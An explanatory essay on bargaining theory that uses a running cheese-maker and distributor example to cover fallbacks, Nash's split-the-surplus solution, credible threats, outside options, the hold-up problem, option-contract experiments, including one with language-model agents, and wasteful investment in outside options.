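# Investing in Outside Options and Threats Before Bargaining

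## How does the prospect of no deal shape the deal?

Bargaining is how parties who could all gain from an agreement decide which agreement to make. For example, a buyer and a seller bargain over a house, a union and an employer over wages, and two governments over a border. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) uses the term for both explicit talks and tacit bargaining, in which adversaries deal with each other through their actions.

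Before talks begin, each party can invest in changing what will happen if they fail. For example, an employee might get a job offer from another firm, a manufacturer might test a second supplier, and a state might buy missiles. These preparations can improve a party's own position without a deal or worsen the other side's. Economists, political scientists and biologists have studied them for decades, and researchers have more recently begun to ask whether AI systems that expect to negotiate would make them too.

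Suppose a cheese-maker and a distributor can together earn 100 in a season, in thousands of dollars, if the distributor carries the cheese. Without a deal, the cheese-maker would earn 20 selling at weekend markets, and the distributor would earn 40 filling its lorries with other goods. These sums are their *fallbacks*, what each gets if they reach no agreement. The pair (20, 40) is the *disagreement point*. The *surplus* is the amount by which their joint earnings from a deal exceed the sum of their fallbacks, here 100 − 20 − 40 = 40.

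Neither party will accept less than its fallback, so the cheese-maker's share must be between 20 and 60. Manea (2016), in *Cooperative Games*, describes the general case, in which two players split a dollar and have alternatives worth p and q. Any split that gives each player at least the value of its alternative is stable. If p and q total more than a dollar, no such split exists and the two do better apart. When the surplus is large, the range of stable splits is wide, and the fallbacks alone do not determine which one the players agree on.

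### Splitting the surplus

John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) proposed the standard way of picking one agreement. It set four requirements for a reasonable solution. Changing the units or the zero point used to measure a party's satisfaction should not change the agreement. No other possible agreement should be better for both parties. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway should make no difference. If the parties' situations are symmetric, their results should be too. The only solution that meets all four requirements is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks.

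When the parties are dividing money and each values every extra dollar equally, subtracting their fallbacks starts both from zero and leaves a surplus of 40 that they can divide in any proportion. Nothing in this reduced problem distinguishes one party from the other, so symmetry requires equal gains. Since they waste nothing, each gains 20. Maximizing the product of their gains gives the same answer. An equal split yields 20 × 20 = 400, while a split of 25 and 15, for example, yields 375. With the fallbacks added back, the cheese-maker ends with 20 + 20 = 40 and the distributor with 40 + 20 = 60.

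In general, let S be the total and d1 and d2 the two fallbacks. Party 1 receives

d1 + (S − d1 − d2)/2 = (S + d1 − d2)/2

and party 2 receives (S + d2 − d1)/2. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, call the rule of equal gains "split-the-surplus". It is one example of a *division rule*, a rule or norm that turns the parties' fallbacks and best possible outcomes into shares.

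The equal split depends on Nash's strong assumptions that the parties are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. The direction of the effect requires much weaker assumptions. According to van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, under all the major solutions a rise in one party's fallback never moves the outcome against that party. They also quote Fisher and Ury's negotiation manual *Getting to Yes*, which gives the idea as practical advice: "The better your BATNA, the greater your power", where BATNA stands for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".

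### What a change in the fallbacks is worth

We can use the formula to calculate how much that advice is worth. Suppose the cheese-maker opens a permanent stall, which raises its earnings without a deal from 20 to 30. Its share of the deal rises from 40 to (100 + 30 − 40)/2 = 45. The share rises by 5 rather than 10 because the higher fallback reduces the surplus to be split from 40 to 30, which lowers the cheese-maker's half by 5.

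Now suppose that the cheese-maker keeps its own fallback at 20 but signs exclusive contracts with other local dairies, so that the distributor has less to carry and would earn only 30 without a deal. The cheese-maker's share is (100 + 20 − 30)/2, which is again 45. This time the surplus grows from 40 to 50, and the cheese-maker takes half of the increase. A party gains fifty cents in the settlement for every dollar by which it raises its own fallback or lowers its rival's.

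The two kinds of spending are no longer equivalent if talks might fail. In that case, the stall would bring in its full 10, while the exclusive contracts would leave the distributor poorer and bring the cheese-maker nothing. With a one-in-five chance of failure, the stall is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average, and the contracts are worth 0.8 × 5 = 4. Improving one's own fallback is therefore partly insurance, whereas damaging the other side's pays off only if there is a deal.

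Unequal bargaining skill also makes raising one's own fallback and lowering the rival's differ in value. Let party 1 capture a fraction b of the surplus, where the equal split has b = ½. An extra dollar on its own fallback is then worth 1 − b to party 1, and a dollar off its rival's is worth b. A party that takes 80 per cent of any surplus gains 80 cents from each dollar it takes off its rival's fallback and only 20 cents from each dollar it adds to its own. Lowering the rival's fallback enlarges the surplus, and this party takes most of the increase. A weak bargainer, with b below ½, gains more from raising its own fallback.

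The cheese-maker and the distributor earn 100 from their deal with or without the stall, so any gain the stall brings the cheese-maker comes from the distributor's share. If the stall cost 4 to build, the two are together 4 worse off. By the time they negotiate, the 4 is a *sunk cost*, money that no later decision can recover. The distributor has no reason to refund any of it, because the cheese-maker will be 4 poorer whether or not they agree.

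To find out whether a party will spend the 4, economists use *backward induction*: they work out what will happen at the last step and then reason back to the step before. A chess player who rejects a tempting capture because of the reply it allows is doing the same. Here the last step is the bargain, which the formula settles. The earlier step is the choice to spend, and the cheese-maker compares a gain of 5 with a cost of 4. Suppose the distributor has a matching opportunity, to spend 4 and raise its own fallback by 10. After subtracting what each has spent, the four possible results are these:

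| Who spends 4 | Cheese-maker | Distributor | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Cheese-maker only | 41 | 55 | 96 |
| Distributor only | 35 | 61 | 96 |
| Both | 36 | 56 | 92 |

The cheese-maker and the distributor each gain 1 by spending, whatever the other does, so both spend. Their fallbacks rise to 30 and 50, but the difference between them stays at 20, so they divide the 100 as they would have if neither had spent, and each ends up 4 worse off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had held back. Kuhn and colleagues write that the mathematician Albert Tucker invented it in 1950 for a seminar he had agreed to give to psychologists at Stanford.

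If building cost 6 in this example, neither party would build just to improve its bargaining position, although a party that doubted they would reach a deal might still build as insurance. Under an equal split, both parties therefore waste money only if shifting a fallback by a dollar costs less than fifty cents. The equal split can also discourage useful investment, because a party that spends money to raise the total, S, by 1 receives only half of the gain.

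### Threats and the power to commit

The cheese-maker doesn't need to promise to sell from the stall if talks fail, because selling will be the best thing left to do. The exclusive contracts need no promise either, because the cheese-maker has already signed them. But much of what one party can do to hurt another lies in the future and would also leave the party that does it worse off.

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture from 1959, reduces coercion to a game with two choices on each side. The victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can then accept that choice or punish it. Threats in this game are weak because punishing usually hurts the punisher too. Suppose the distributor warns that, unless it gets better terms, it will flood the weekend markets with cheap cheese, which would cost the cheese-maker 16 and the distributor itself 10. The cheese-maker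 can ignore this warning by backward induction. Once it has refused and the talks are over, flooding the markets would only lose the distributor money, so the distributor won't do it. A *credible threat* is one that its maker would want, or is bound, to carry out after a refusal. A landlord's threat to let a flat to the next applicant is credible because the landlord would rather have a tenant than an empty flat.

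Nash's general theory of games did not rule out empty threats. Kuhn and colleagues describe how the economist Reinhard Selten noticed that strategies could include irrational moves and still satisfy Nash's definition of equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Selten's remedy, subgame perfection, requires every planned move to be sensible when the player would have to make it.

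In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his bargaining theory to situations involving threats, and avoided the problem of credibility by assuming that threats are binding. Each party first commits irrevocably to what it will do if talks fail. The parties then divide the gains from agreement, with the outcome those two commitments would produce as their fallbacks. The parties' choices therefore determine the fallbacks, which the earlier theory took as given.

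Suppose the cheese-maker can also threaten a press campaign that would cost it 5 and the distributor 15. The cheese-maker's share depends only on the difference d1 − d2. Committing to the campaign lowers d1 by 5 and d2 by 15, which raises the difference by 10 and the cheese-maker's share by 5. If the distributor commits to flooding the markets, d2 falls by 10 and d1 by 16, which raises the distributor's share by 3. Each party gains from committing to its threat whatever the other does, so both commit. The fallbacks drop from 20 and 40 to −1 and 15, and the parties settle at 42 for the cheese-maker and 58 for the distributor. When payoffs are in money, a threat is worth making whenever it would cost the rival more than the party making it, and it raises that party's share by half the difference.

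One party wants d1 − d2 to be as large as possible and the other wants it as small as possible, so their interests in choosing threats are directly opposed even though both want the deal. Harsanyi, in the seminar by Kuhn and colleagues, credits Nash with showing that the best threats have "maximin and minimax properties", like the best strategies in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. This means each party picks the threat that does best against the most damaging reply.

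A threat can leave its target worse off than if no one had proposed a deal. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives an example with two players who would each get 3 by pursuing their own interests. With those payoffs as the disagreement point, Nash's solution gives each player 4. But the second player could instead take an action that would cut its own payoff to 2 and the first player's to −3. If it can commit to that action, the settlement moves to 2.5 for the first player and 4.75 for the second. (Treutlein reports these as gains over the threat point, 5.5 and 2.75.) The first player accepts 2.5, less than the 3 it would have had without bargaining, because refusing now brings −3.

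Treutlein raises two objections to taking such threats as the starting point. First, people often cannot bind themselves to an act they would regret, and without that power the second player, once refused, would go back to the action that gives it 3. Second, rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, in which case the threat should not count when the parties measure their gains. The first objection is weaker when the parties meet repeatedly. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce extend Nash's solution to repeated games with contracts and find enforcing threats much less problematic there than in Nash's one-off setting. Whether refusing to yield is a workable policy is harder to say, since it depends on what potential threateners believe about it beforehand.

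Nash's model is also limited in what it can show about preparation, because threats cost nothing in it. The parties agree, so the press campaign and the flood of cheese never happen, and the total is still 100. Anbarci and colleagues point out that the parties' choice of threat point in Nash's model does not affect how much there is to divide. In Anbarci and colleagues' own model, and in most of the work on arming, each party must first make a costly and irreversible investment in the means of threatening, which raises its own threat payoff and shrinks the set of possible agreements. If the campaign and the flood each required 6 in advance, the cheese-maker and the distributor would have 88 left to divide. The cheese-maker would still arm if its threat were worth more than 6 to it, but at the values above, 5 and 3, neither party would.

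### When an alternative leaves the price alone

The arithmetic so far assumes that every dollar of the cheese-maker's 20 and the distributor's 40 affects the bargain, which is often untrue. An *outside option* is an alternative that a party can leave the negotiation to take, such as a contract with another distributor. Van Damme and Lang cite the outside-option principle of Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), which holds that options a party could not credibly take are irrelevant.

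The principle changes the answer in the running example. Suppose that neither party earns anything while the talks drag on, and that the 20 and the 40 are available only to a party that walks out for good. Two equally patient parties would end near 50 each, because delay hurts both equally. The distributor may threaten to leave for its 40, but leaving would cost it 10, so the cheese-maker has no reason to give way. The split therefore stays near 50 and 50, whereas the equal-split formula gave 40 and 60. If the distributor's alternative improved to 65, its threat to leave would be credible. The cheese-maker would have to match the 65, and the distributor would get that amount, whereas the formula would give it 72.5.

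A party deciding how much to spend therefore faces a threshold instead of a steady return of fifty cents on the dollar. The cheese-maker gains nothing in the bargain from a stall that raises its alternative from 20 to 30, or from damaging an alternative that the distributor would not have taken. Once the cheese-maker's alternative is worth more than 50, each further dollar of its value adds a full dollar to the cheese-maker's share. Which calculation applies depends on when the alternative pays. A stall that trades every weekend during the talks supports the cheese-maker through a deadlock, so it counts as a fallback in the formula, much as a strike fund does for a union. An alternative that requires leaving the talks also counts as a fallback if the talks might collapse against the wishes of both sides.

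An alternative can also fail to move the price because the other side cannot see it. Van Damme and Lang study parties who know what every agreement is worth to each of them, and that some agreement beats none, but do not know how much the other values its fallback. In their simplest case, two players must give an indivisible dollar to one of them, and each gets 25 cents if they fail to agree. How much a player dislikes risk determines how it values the sure 25 cents relative to an even chance at the dollar. If both players are known to prefer the even chance, any procedure that treats them alike and always reaches agreement must give each an even chance at the dollar, whatever their private attitudes to risk.

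The reasoning is simplest when one party's fallback reveals nothing about the other's. If claiming a good fallback won a larger share and never put the deal at risk, everyone would claim one, and the claim would carry no information. Van Damme and Lang prove that the result also holds when the fallbacks are correlated, provided that the parties can trade gains at a constant rate, as they can with money, and that every combination of fallbacks is possible. A procedure that rewards good fallbacks must therefore sometimes end without a deal, even though a deal would have been better for both parties. A party that secretly builds an alternative can profit from it in the settlement only by running that risk or by proving that the alternative exists.

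## Why does expecting to bargain discourage useful investment?

In the examples so far, spending before the talks changed only how the cheese-maker and the distributor divided their 100, but other preparations can make the total larger. The cheese-maker might learn to make the kind of cheese that the distributor's customers like best, or the distributor might fit its lorries with racks for that cheese. Both parties could gain from such an investment, but if one of them pays for it before they agree on a price, that party sinks the whole cost and the other may capture part of the return. Economists call this the *hold-up* problem.

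Che and Sákovics (2019), in *To trade, or not to trade, that is the question*, name two conditions that make hold-up hard to overcome. First, no court can verify the investment, as with effort or skill, so the parties cannot write a contract that pays for it directly. Second, the investment is *relationship-specific*, meaning it creates more value with this partner than elsewhere. A *general investment* is much safer because the investor keeps its value after leaving the partner.

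### How much value is lost

Suppose the cheese-maker spends an amount i on learning to make the distributor's favourite cheese, and this adds 4√i to what the two earn together, again in thousands of dollars. The first 1 spent adds 4, but adding another 4 takes 3 more. Their joint net gain is largest when the last dollar spent adds one dollar, which happens at i = 4. That investment adds 8 and costs 4, for a net gain of 4.

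Now suppose they settle the price only after the cheese-maker has spent the money. No other buyer wants this cheese, so the investment doesn't change either side's fallback, and under the equal split the cheese-maker receives half of the value its investment adds. Investing 4 would bring it 4, which only repays the cost. Investing 1 brings it 2, for a profit of 1, the most it can make. It therefore invests 1, which adds 4 in total, and the net gain is 3 instead of 4.

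The distributor also loses, since it receives 2 instead of the 4 it would have received from the larger investment. It would like to promise a better price in advance, but without a binding contract the cheese-maker has no reason to believe the promise, because once the cheese-maker has invested, the distributor does better by bargaining as usual.

The loss is smaller if the cheese-maker could still earn a fraction g of the added value elsewhere after a break-up. Investing then raises its fallback as well as the total, so it keeps (1 + g)/2 of the value it adds. If g is one half, it keeps three quarters, invests 2.25 and produces a net gain of 3.75. If g is 1, the investment is wholly general and the cheese-maker invests the full 4.

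Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, analysed the problem for a firm's shareholders and a union. Without binding contracts, capital implicitly costs the shareholders more than its purchase price, and this implicit cost rises with the union's power. The cheese-maker, which keeps half the return, likewise invests only where a dollar spent adds at least two dollars of value, as if each dollar cost it two. Shareholders always lose from the lack of a binding contract, while the union gains if its power is below a critical level and loses if its power is above it.

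Suppose a binding contract lets the parties in the cheese example fix the investment at 4 and divide the net gain of 4 in proportion to their bargaining power.

| Partner's share | Investment without a contract | Net gain to both | Partner receives | Partner would receive with a binding contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.25 | 3.75 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.44 | 1.28 | 3.20 |

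A weak partner does well without a contract because it takes a quarter of the added value and pays none of the cost. A partner able to take 80 per cent deters nearly all of the investment and ends up with less than a partner that takes half. Here, the partner's return falls as its share rises above 50 per cent.

### Ownership as a fallback

Watson and Wignall (2010), in *Hold-Up and Durable Trading Opportunities*, credit the first descriptions of hold-up to Oliver Williamson's work of the 1970s and to Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. Appropriable rents are what a specialised asset earns with the current trading partner beyond what it could earn elsewhere, and the partner can try to take them. Klein and colleagues assume that as these rents grow, the cost of contracting rises faster than the cost of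 merging. Firms with very specialised assets should therefore tend to merge with their trading partners (vertical integration).

This leaves open why a merger would help, since the manager of a newly acquired division still has to bargain with head office. In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart offered an answer, which Hart and John Moore developed in 1990. A contract cannot list every use of an asset, and the owner decides on any use the contract leaves out. As Che and Sákovics describe the theory, ownership works by changing what each party gets if they disagree, and the parties then bargain from those fallbacks as Nash proposed.

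Suppose the cheese-maker invests by learning to age cheese in one particular cellar. If the distributor owns the cellar, a cheese-maker who leaves can no longer use that skill, so the cheese-maker keeps half of the added value and invests 1. If the cheese-maker owns the cellar, it could leave and sell aged cheese to others. Suppose those sales would preserve half of the added value. The cheese-maker then keeps three quarters of the added value in a deal with the distributor, and invests 2.25, as in the calculation above. In both cases, the parties reach a deal and age the cheese in the same cellar, and the investment differs only because of what would happen if they didn't agree.

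Giving the cellar to the cheese-maker weakens the distributor's incentive to invest. The distributor may also need to learn something, such as how to sell aged cheese, and it too would keep three quarters of the value it adds if it owned the cellar and half otherwise. If the distributor's investment j adds 8√j, owning the cellar raises the net gain from that investment from 12 to 15. The net gain from the cheese-maker's investment is then 3 instead of 3.75, so the two are better off overall with the distributor as owner. In this theory, a merger therefore moves the hold-up problem from one party to the other without removing it. One firm should buy another when control raises the productivity of its own managers more than it lowers that of the other firm's managers.

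Che and Sákovics find that this advice can change when the parties can keep investing while they negotiate. Suppose the distributor expects the cheese-maker to invest tomorrow if they don't agree today. It then offers worse terms to a cheese-maker who has not yet invested, because agreeing now would save the cheese-maker the cost of investing. As a result, the cheese-maker gains less by holding back. When talks are unlikely to break down, the remaining danger is that a party will wait for its no-deal payoff instead of investing. A contract that lowers either party's no-deal payoff can then encourage investment. For this reason, joint ownership of assets that are useful only together can be the best arrangement, although the standard theory advises against it.

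### What a contract can protect

Even if a contract cannot mention the investment, it can fix a price and a quantity, which determine what the parties get if later talks fail. *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment* (Edlin and Reichelstein, 1996) studies a seller who signs such a contract and then invests to lower its production costs. The parties later learn how much is worth trading and renegotiate.

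Suppose the contract is for 100 cheeses and the investment saves a dollar on each one. If demand is high and the best number to make is 150, the cheese-maker keeps the saving on the first 100 but splits the saving on the other 50 evenly with the distributor, so it receives 125 of the 150 dollars. Edlin and Reichelstein call the 25 dollars it loses a "holdup tax". If demand is low and the best number is 50, the cheese-maker can still insist on delivering 100, and the distributor has to pay it to deliver fewer. Lower costs make that threat more valuable, so the cheese-maker gains 75 dollars from an investment that saves only 50. The extra 25 is a "breach subsidy". If high and low demand are equally likely, the tax and the subsidy cancel, and the cheese-maker invests the efficient amount.

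Whether this works depends on how courts enforce the contract. Under *specific performance*, a court orders the parties to do what they agreed to. Under *expectation damages*, the more common remedy, a party may break the contract if it pays the other what that party would have earned had the contract been carried out. When only one party invests, either remedy can give it the right incentive. When both invest, expectation damages generally fail because the party that breaks the contract gets no breach subsidy, but specific performance can still work if costs and values meet a technical condition. The price must also give one party a reason to sue, since a contract that nobody would enforce doesn't change the fallbacks.

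These remedies protect a seller who lowers its own costs, but a seller who makes the product better for the buyer is much harder to protect. In the formula from the previous section, the seller's share is (S + d1 − d2)/2. Without a contract, an improvement worth 12 to the buyer raises S by 12 and the seller's share by 6. If a contract guarantees delivery at a set price, the buyer would enjoy the improvement even if later talks failed, so d2 also rises by 12 and the seller gains nothing. Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch examined such investments in 1999. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) summarise their result that a contract the parties can renegotiate may do no better than no contract.

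### An experiment with option contracts

An option contract seems to offer a way round this, because it lets the buyer reject a product that the seller has not improved. Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, ran a laboratory experiment with 960 participants. A seller could spend 8 euros to adapt a unit for one buyer, which raised its value to that buyer from 10 to 22 and so created a net gain of 4. The buyer could see whether the seller had adapted the unit, but no contract could depend on it, and each pair played once. The contract price was 15. Yao and colleagues give the number of pairs in which the seller invested, counting pairs in which someone declined to take part as cases of no investment:

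| Contract | What happens after the seller's choice | Prediction | Pairs with investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Buyer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer | No investment | 22 of 53 (41.5%) |
| Fixed price | Sale at 15 | No investment | 15 of 64 (23.4%) |
| Option | Buyer may buy at 15; otherwise no sale | Investment | 50 of 55 (90.9%) |
| Renegotiable option | Buyer may buy at 15 or make its own offer | No investment | 43 of 64 (67.2%) |

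The predictions follow from backward induction. With a plain option, the buyer pays 15 for a unit worth 22 and refuses one worth 10. The seller therefore earns 15 − 8 = 7 by adapting and nothing otherwise. With a renegotiable option, a buyer who sees an adapted unit can let the option lapse and offer 1. The seller has already spent 8 on adapting and would lose all of it by refusing, so they accept and lose 7. A seller who foresees this offer won't adapt.

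The failure depends on the buyer being able to cancel the option and still trade afterward. Watson and Wignall study a public-relations firm that designs a logo for a health-care company. If the company can renegotiate the price but must then either install the logo at the agreed price or never use it, the firm can safely refuse a lower offer, because the company would rather pay than go without. An option then produces efficient investment despite renegotiation. This result no longer holds if the investor also takes the last step in the trade, as when an agency designs an advertisement and puts it up on its own billboard. The agency can then secure no more than its bargaining share of the value, and won't invest if that share is less than the cost. But when a seller's investment lowers its own costs, *Option Contracts and Renegotiation* (Nöldeke and Schmidt, 1995) shows that an option held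 by the seller is enough for efficient investment, provided that courts can verify delivery.

In Hoppe and Schmitz's game, two thirds of sellers invested even though the buyer could make a new offer after declining. This may be partly because people punish offers they consider unfair. A seller who refuses an offer of 1 for an adapted unit gives up 1 and costs the buyer 21. In *Hold-up*, Dufwenberg, Smith and Van Essen (2009) argue that a desire for revenge makes such refusals credible and so reduces hold-up, but only when the investor controls the proceeds of the investment. Their experiment supports this prediction.

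Revenge helps explain why 41.5 per cent of pairs invested with no contract at all. It doesn't explain the rise to 67.2 per cent, because the buyer is as free to name a price after declining the option as without a contract. Hoppe and Schmitz cautiously suggest that the contract served as a reference point, an idea Hart and Moore proposed in 2008. On this view, both parties treat the 15 mentioned in the contract they signed as what the seller is entitled to, so an offer of 1 looks like a breach of faith. *Reference Points in Renegotiations* (Bartling and Schmidt, 2012) tested the idea more directly and found that an initial contract changed the outcome of renegotiation even when the parties' fallbacks were identical. This protection comes from human attitudes, not from the payoffs, and the language models that Yao and colleagues put in the same game never invested under the renegotiable option.

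Under the outside-option principle from the previous section, a distributor whose alternative is good enough to set the price receives exactly the value of that alternative, and the cheese-maker keeps every extra dollar its investment creates. A strong alternative for the distributor should therefore eliminate hold-up. Yao and colleagues report that Randolph Sloof and colleagues tested this prediction in 2004. Investment remained below the efficient level when the alternative set the price, and hold-up was milder than predicted when it did not.

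### Coal mines and car bodies

Hold-up is difficult to observe among real firms. If managers foresee it, they will sign a long contract, merge with the partner or not invest. Researchers can then study mostly protected investments, because investments that were never made leave no record.

Edlin and Reichelstein cite Paul Joskow's 1987 paper for a classic example of relationship-specific investment, a power station built beside a coal mine. The location saves on transport, but once the station is there, the mine's owner can demand a higher price because bringing coal from elsewhere would be expensive. Joskow found that utilities and coal suppliers signed longer contracts where relationship-specific investments mattered more. This is good evidence that firms see the danger and act to avoid it, but it doesn't show how much investment is lost to hold-up where contracts are weak.

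The other classic example is Fisher Body, which used specialised dies to stamp bodies for General Motors cars. General Motors bought 60 per cent of the company in 1919 and the remaining 40 per cent in 1926, and Klein and colleagues explained the second purchase as an escape from hold-up. *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (Klein 1988) describes their work as an extension of Ronald Coase's "The Nature of the Firm", but Coase later criticised the Fisher Body story and denied that any hold-up had taken place. The 1926 purchase alone doesn't show that hold-up occurred, because General Motors might also have wanted to coordinate the production of bodies and cars more closely. Even if Klein's account is right, it is a single case, and the coal contracts are better evidence that hold-up affects what firms do.

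## When do bargainers overspend on alternatives they will not use?

Under the equal split, an investor receives only half of the gain from a useful investment, which discourages such investment. A party also receives fifty cents more for every dollar it adds to its own fallback. If the parties are going to agree anyway, a better fallback does not increase their combined payoff, so whatever the party spends on improving it is wasted.

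Suppose a new supermarket customer raises the value of the deal between the cheese-maker and the distributor from 100 to 140, while their fallbacks stay at 20 and 40. If neither spends anything, they receive 60 and 80. Either can raise its fallback by x at a cost of x²/80, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Raising its fallback by x increases a party's settlement by x/2, or fifty cents for each dollar of fallback. The cost of one more dollar of fallback is x/40 dollars, which reaches fifty cents at x = 20. Each party therefore raises its fallback by 20 and pays 400/80 = 5.

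If only the cheese-maker spends 5 to raise its fallback, its share rises from 60 to 70, a net gain of 5. If both parties spend 5, the fallbacks rise to 40 and 60 but the shares stay at 60 and 80, so each party is 5 worse off than if neither had spent. The parties waste more when fallbacks are cheaper to raise. At a cost of x²/100, each would raise its fallback by 25 and spend 6.25.

### Time taken from useful work

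The loss grows when preparing an alternative takes time or money that could have improved the deal. Suppose the cheese-maker can spend an hour refining the distributor's favourite recipe, which adds 30 dollars to their joint earnings, or an hour looking for other buyers of its aged cheese, which adds 40 dollars to its fallback. Under the equal split, the cheese-maker gains 15 dollars from refining the recipe and 20 from searching. It therefore searches, and the pair forgoes 30 dollars for each hour spent.

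One remedy is to make the alternative less rewarding. *Joint Ventures and the Property Rights Theory of the Firm* (Gattai and Natale, 2014) explains that joint ownership performs badly in the standard theory of ownership because each owner can veto the other's use of the assets. Neither can rely on the assets after a break-up, so both invest less. *A Theory of Joint Asset Ownership* (Cai, 2003) shows that this weakness can be useful when the parties choose between general and specific investment. Suppose the cheese-maker and the distributor own the ageing cellar jointly, so that an hour of looking for other buyers adds only 10 dollars to the cheese-maker's fallback. The search now pays 5 dollars and the recipe still pays 15, so the cheese-maker works on the recipe.

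Cai finds that joint ownership is best when general and specific investments are substitutes and the partners end up trading with each other. When the investments are complements, meaning more of one makes the other more worthwhile, the standard advice against joint ownership holds. That advice may also hold for investments in physical assets. Schmitz finds that if the parties can choose how specific these investments are, and one party's investments are more productive, they always agree to make that party the sole owner.

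Sometimes the investor uses the general investment inside the relationship, where it produces less than a specific one would have. Chatterjee and Chiu's *When Does Competition Lead to Efficient Investments?* gives the example of a software company that can write either a program tailored to one client or a generic program for any client, at the same cost. Suppose the tailored program is worth 100 to that client and nothing to anyone else, and the generic one is worth 70 to any client. The company would split the tailored program's value with its only possible buyer and get 50. If there are more clients than software companies, clients bid the price of the generic program up to nearly 70, so the company writes that one, although it creates 30 less in value. When there are as many companies as clients, clients no longer bid up the price, and the company does better with the tailored program.

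### Paying someone not to look elsewhere

The cheese-maker and the distributor could avoid wasting the 10 by agreeing before either spends anything. If they expect to end up with 55 and 75 after preparing, both would gain from any split of the 140 that gives the cheese-maker more than 55 and the distributor more than 75.

The same idea applies when only one side can prepare. *Preemptive Offers versus Counter Offers with Investments in Fallback Positions* (Aköz, Anbarcı and Rong, 2018) uses the example of a professor who gives seminars at other universities to attract an outside offer. The seminars take time and travel and add nothing to what she and her own university produce. Her administrator can wait for the outside offer and match it, or make an offer before she starts looking. In the model the university has all the bargaining power, so it pays her exactly what her best outside offer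 is worth.

Suppose a professor is worth 100 to her university and could get 40 elsewhere without any effort. Raising that outside offer by a costs her a²/40. She stops at a = 20, where raising the offer by another dollar would cost her a dollar, and by then she has spent 10. If the university waits, it has to match an offer of 60, which leaves her with 50 after her costs and the university with 40. If it offers her 50 at the start, she has no reason to refuse, because searching would leave her no better off. The university then keeps 50, so it gains all of the 10 she would have spent. She still benefits from being able to search, because the early offer is 10 more than she could originally get elsewhere.

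Aköz and colleagues prove that under full information this early offer is the only equilibrium outcome. The result depends on the professor's acceptance being final. If she could take the raise and still search for an outside offer, she would, and the university would have to match that offer.

When the administrator cannot see how strong her position is, one early offer no longer suits every case. Suppose she might instead be a weak candidate, who would get nothing elsewhere without searching. Her net value from searching would then be 20 − 10 = 10, so she would accept an early offer of 10. If the administrator can make only one offer and thinks the two cases equally likely, his options are these:

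| Administrator's choice | Weak professor | Strong professor | University keeps, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer 50 early | Accepts | Accepts | 50 |
| Offer 10 early | Accepts | Refuses, searches and leaves | 45 |
| Wait and match | Gets 20 | Gets 60 | 60 |

The administrator does best to wait here, even though the professor spends 10 on the search whether she is weak or strong. He learns from the outside offer how much he has to pay, so he avoids giving a weak professor 50. Under the formulas of Aköz and colleagues, he waits whenever the chance that she is strong is between 20 and 75 per cent. He offers 50 early above that range and 10 early below it. Early offers therefore don't prevent wasteful spending on the search when the administrator is most uncertain.

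He is also more inclined to wait when she would spend little on searching. If each search effort cost twice as much, a²/20, she would search less and spend only 5 in total. Waiting would then be best for any chance between about 9 and 87.5 per cent.

If the administrator can make a second offer, he does better by offering 10 first and matching the outside offer of a professor who refuses. Only a strong professor then searches, and the university keeps 65 on average. Aköz et al. note that administrators tend to avoid second offers. Colleagues may not want someone back who has turned the department down, and the professor may take the low first offer as a sign of how little the department values her.

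Hiding the search itself doesn't necessarily help the person searching. In *Investing in Outside Options in Bargaining* (De Magistris, 2021), a buyer looks for another vendor, and the seller sees neither the effort nor the price found. If the bargaining procedure favours the seller, the buyer gambles on a search that ends in either a very cheap alternative or a useless one. The seller charges the full value of the good, so the buyer buys from the seller only when the search has failed and benefits from searching only by buying elsewhere. If the seller can observe the search and the two can sign a contract beforehand, the seller instead offers a price just low enough that searching isn't worthwhile for the buyer.

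### Investing to look strong

A party may also spend money to make its alternative look better than it is when the other side cannot observe the alternative's value. Goldlücke and Schmitz (2011), in *Investments as Signals of Outside Options*, study a seller who improves a product for one buyer and privately knows what fraction of the product's value the seller could earn without that buyer. The buyer sees the investment and then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

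Suppose the cheese-maker can spend i to develop a cheese worth 4√i to the cheese-maker and distributor together. A weak cheese-maker could get a quarter of that value elsewhere, and a strong one three quarters. If the distributor knew which type it faced, it would offer exactly what the cheese-maker could get elsewhere. A weak cheese-maker would then spend 0.25 on a cheese worth 2, and a strong one would spend 2.25 on a cheese worth 6.

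If the distributor can't tell weak cheese-makers from strong ones, a weak cheese-maker can also spend 2.25 and hope to be taken for a strong one. The cheese is worth 6 to the distributor. Every cheese-maker would accept an offer of 4.5, which leaves the distributor 1.5. Only weak ones would accept 1.5, which leaves the distributor 4.5 when the cheese-maker is weak and nothing when it is strong. If no more than a third of cheese-makers are weak, the distributor does best to offer 4.5 every time. All of them then invest 2.25 and every deal succeeds, so hiding the alternatives has eased the hold-up problem. Weak and strong cheese-makers receive the same offer, which agrees with van Damme and Lang's result that private fallbacks cannot affect the terms unless some deals fail.

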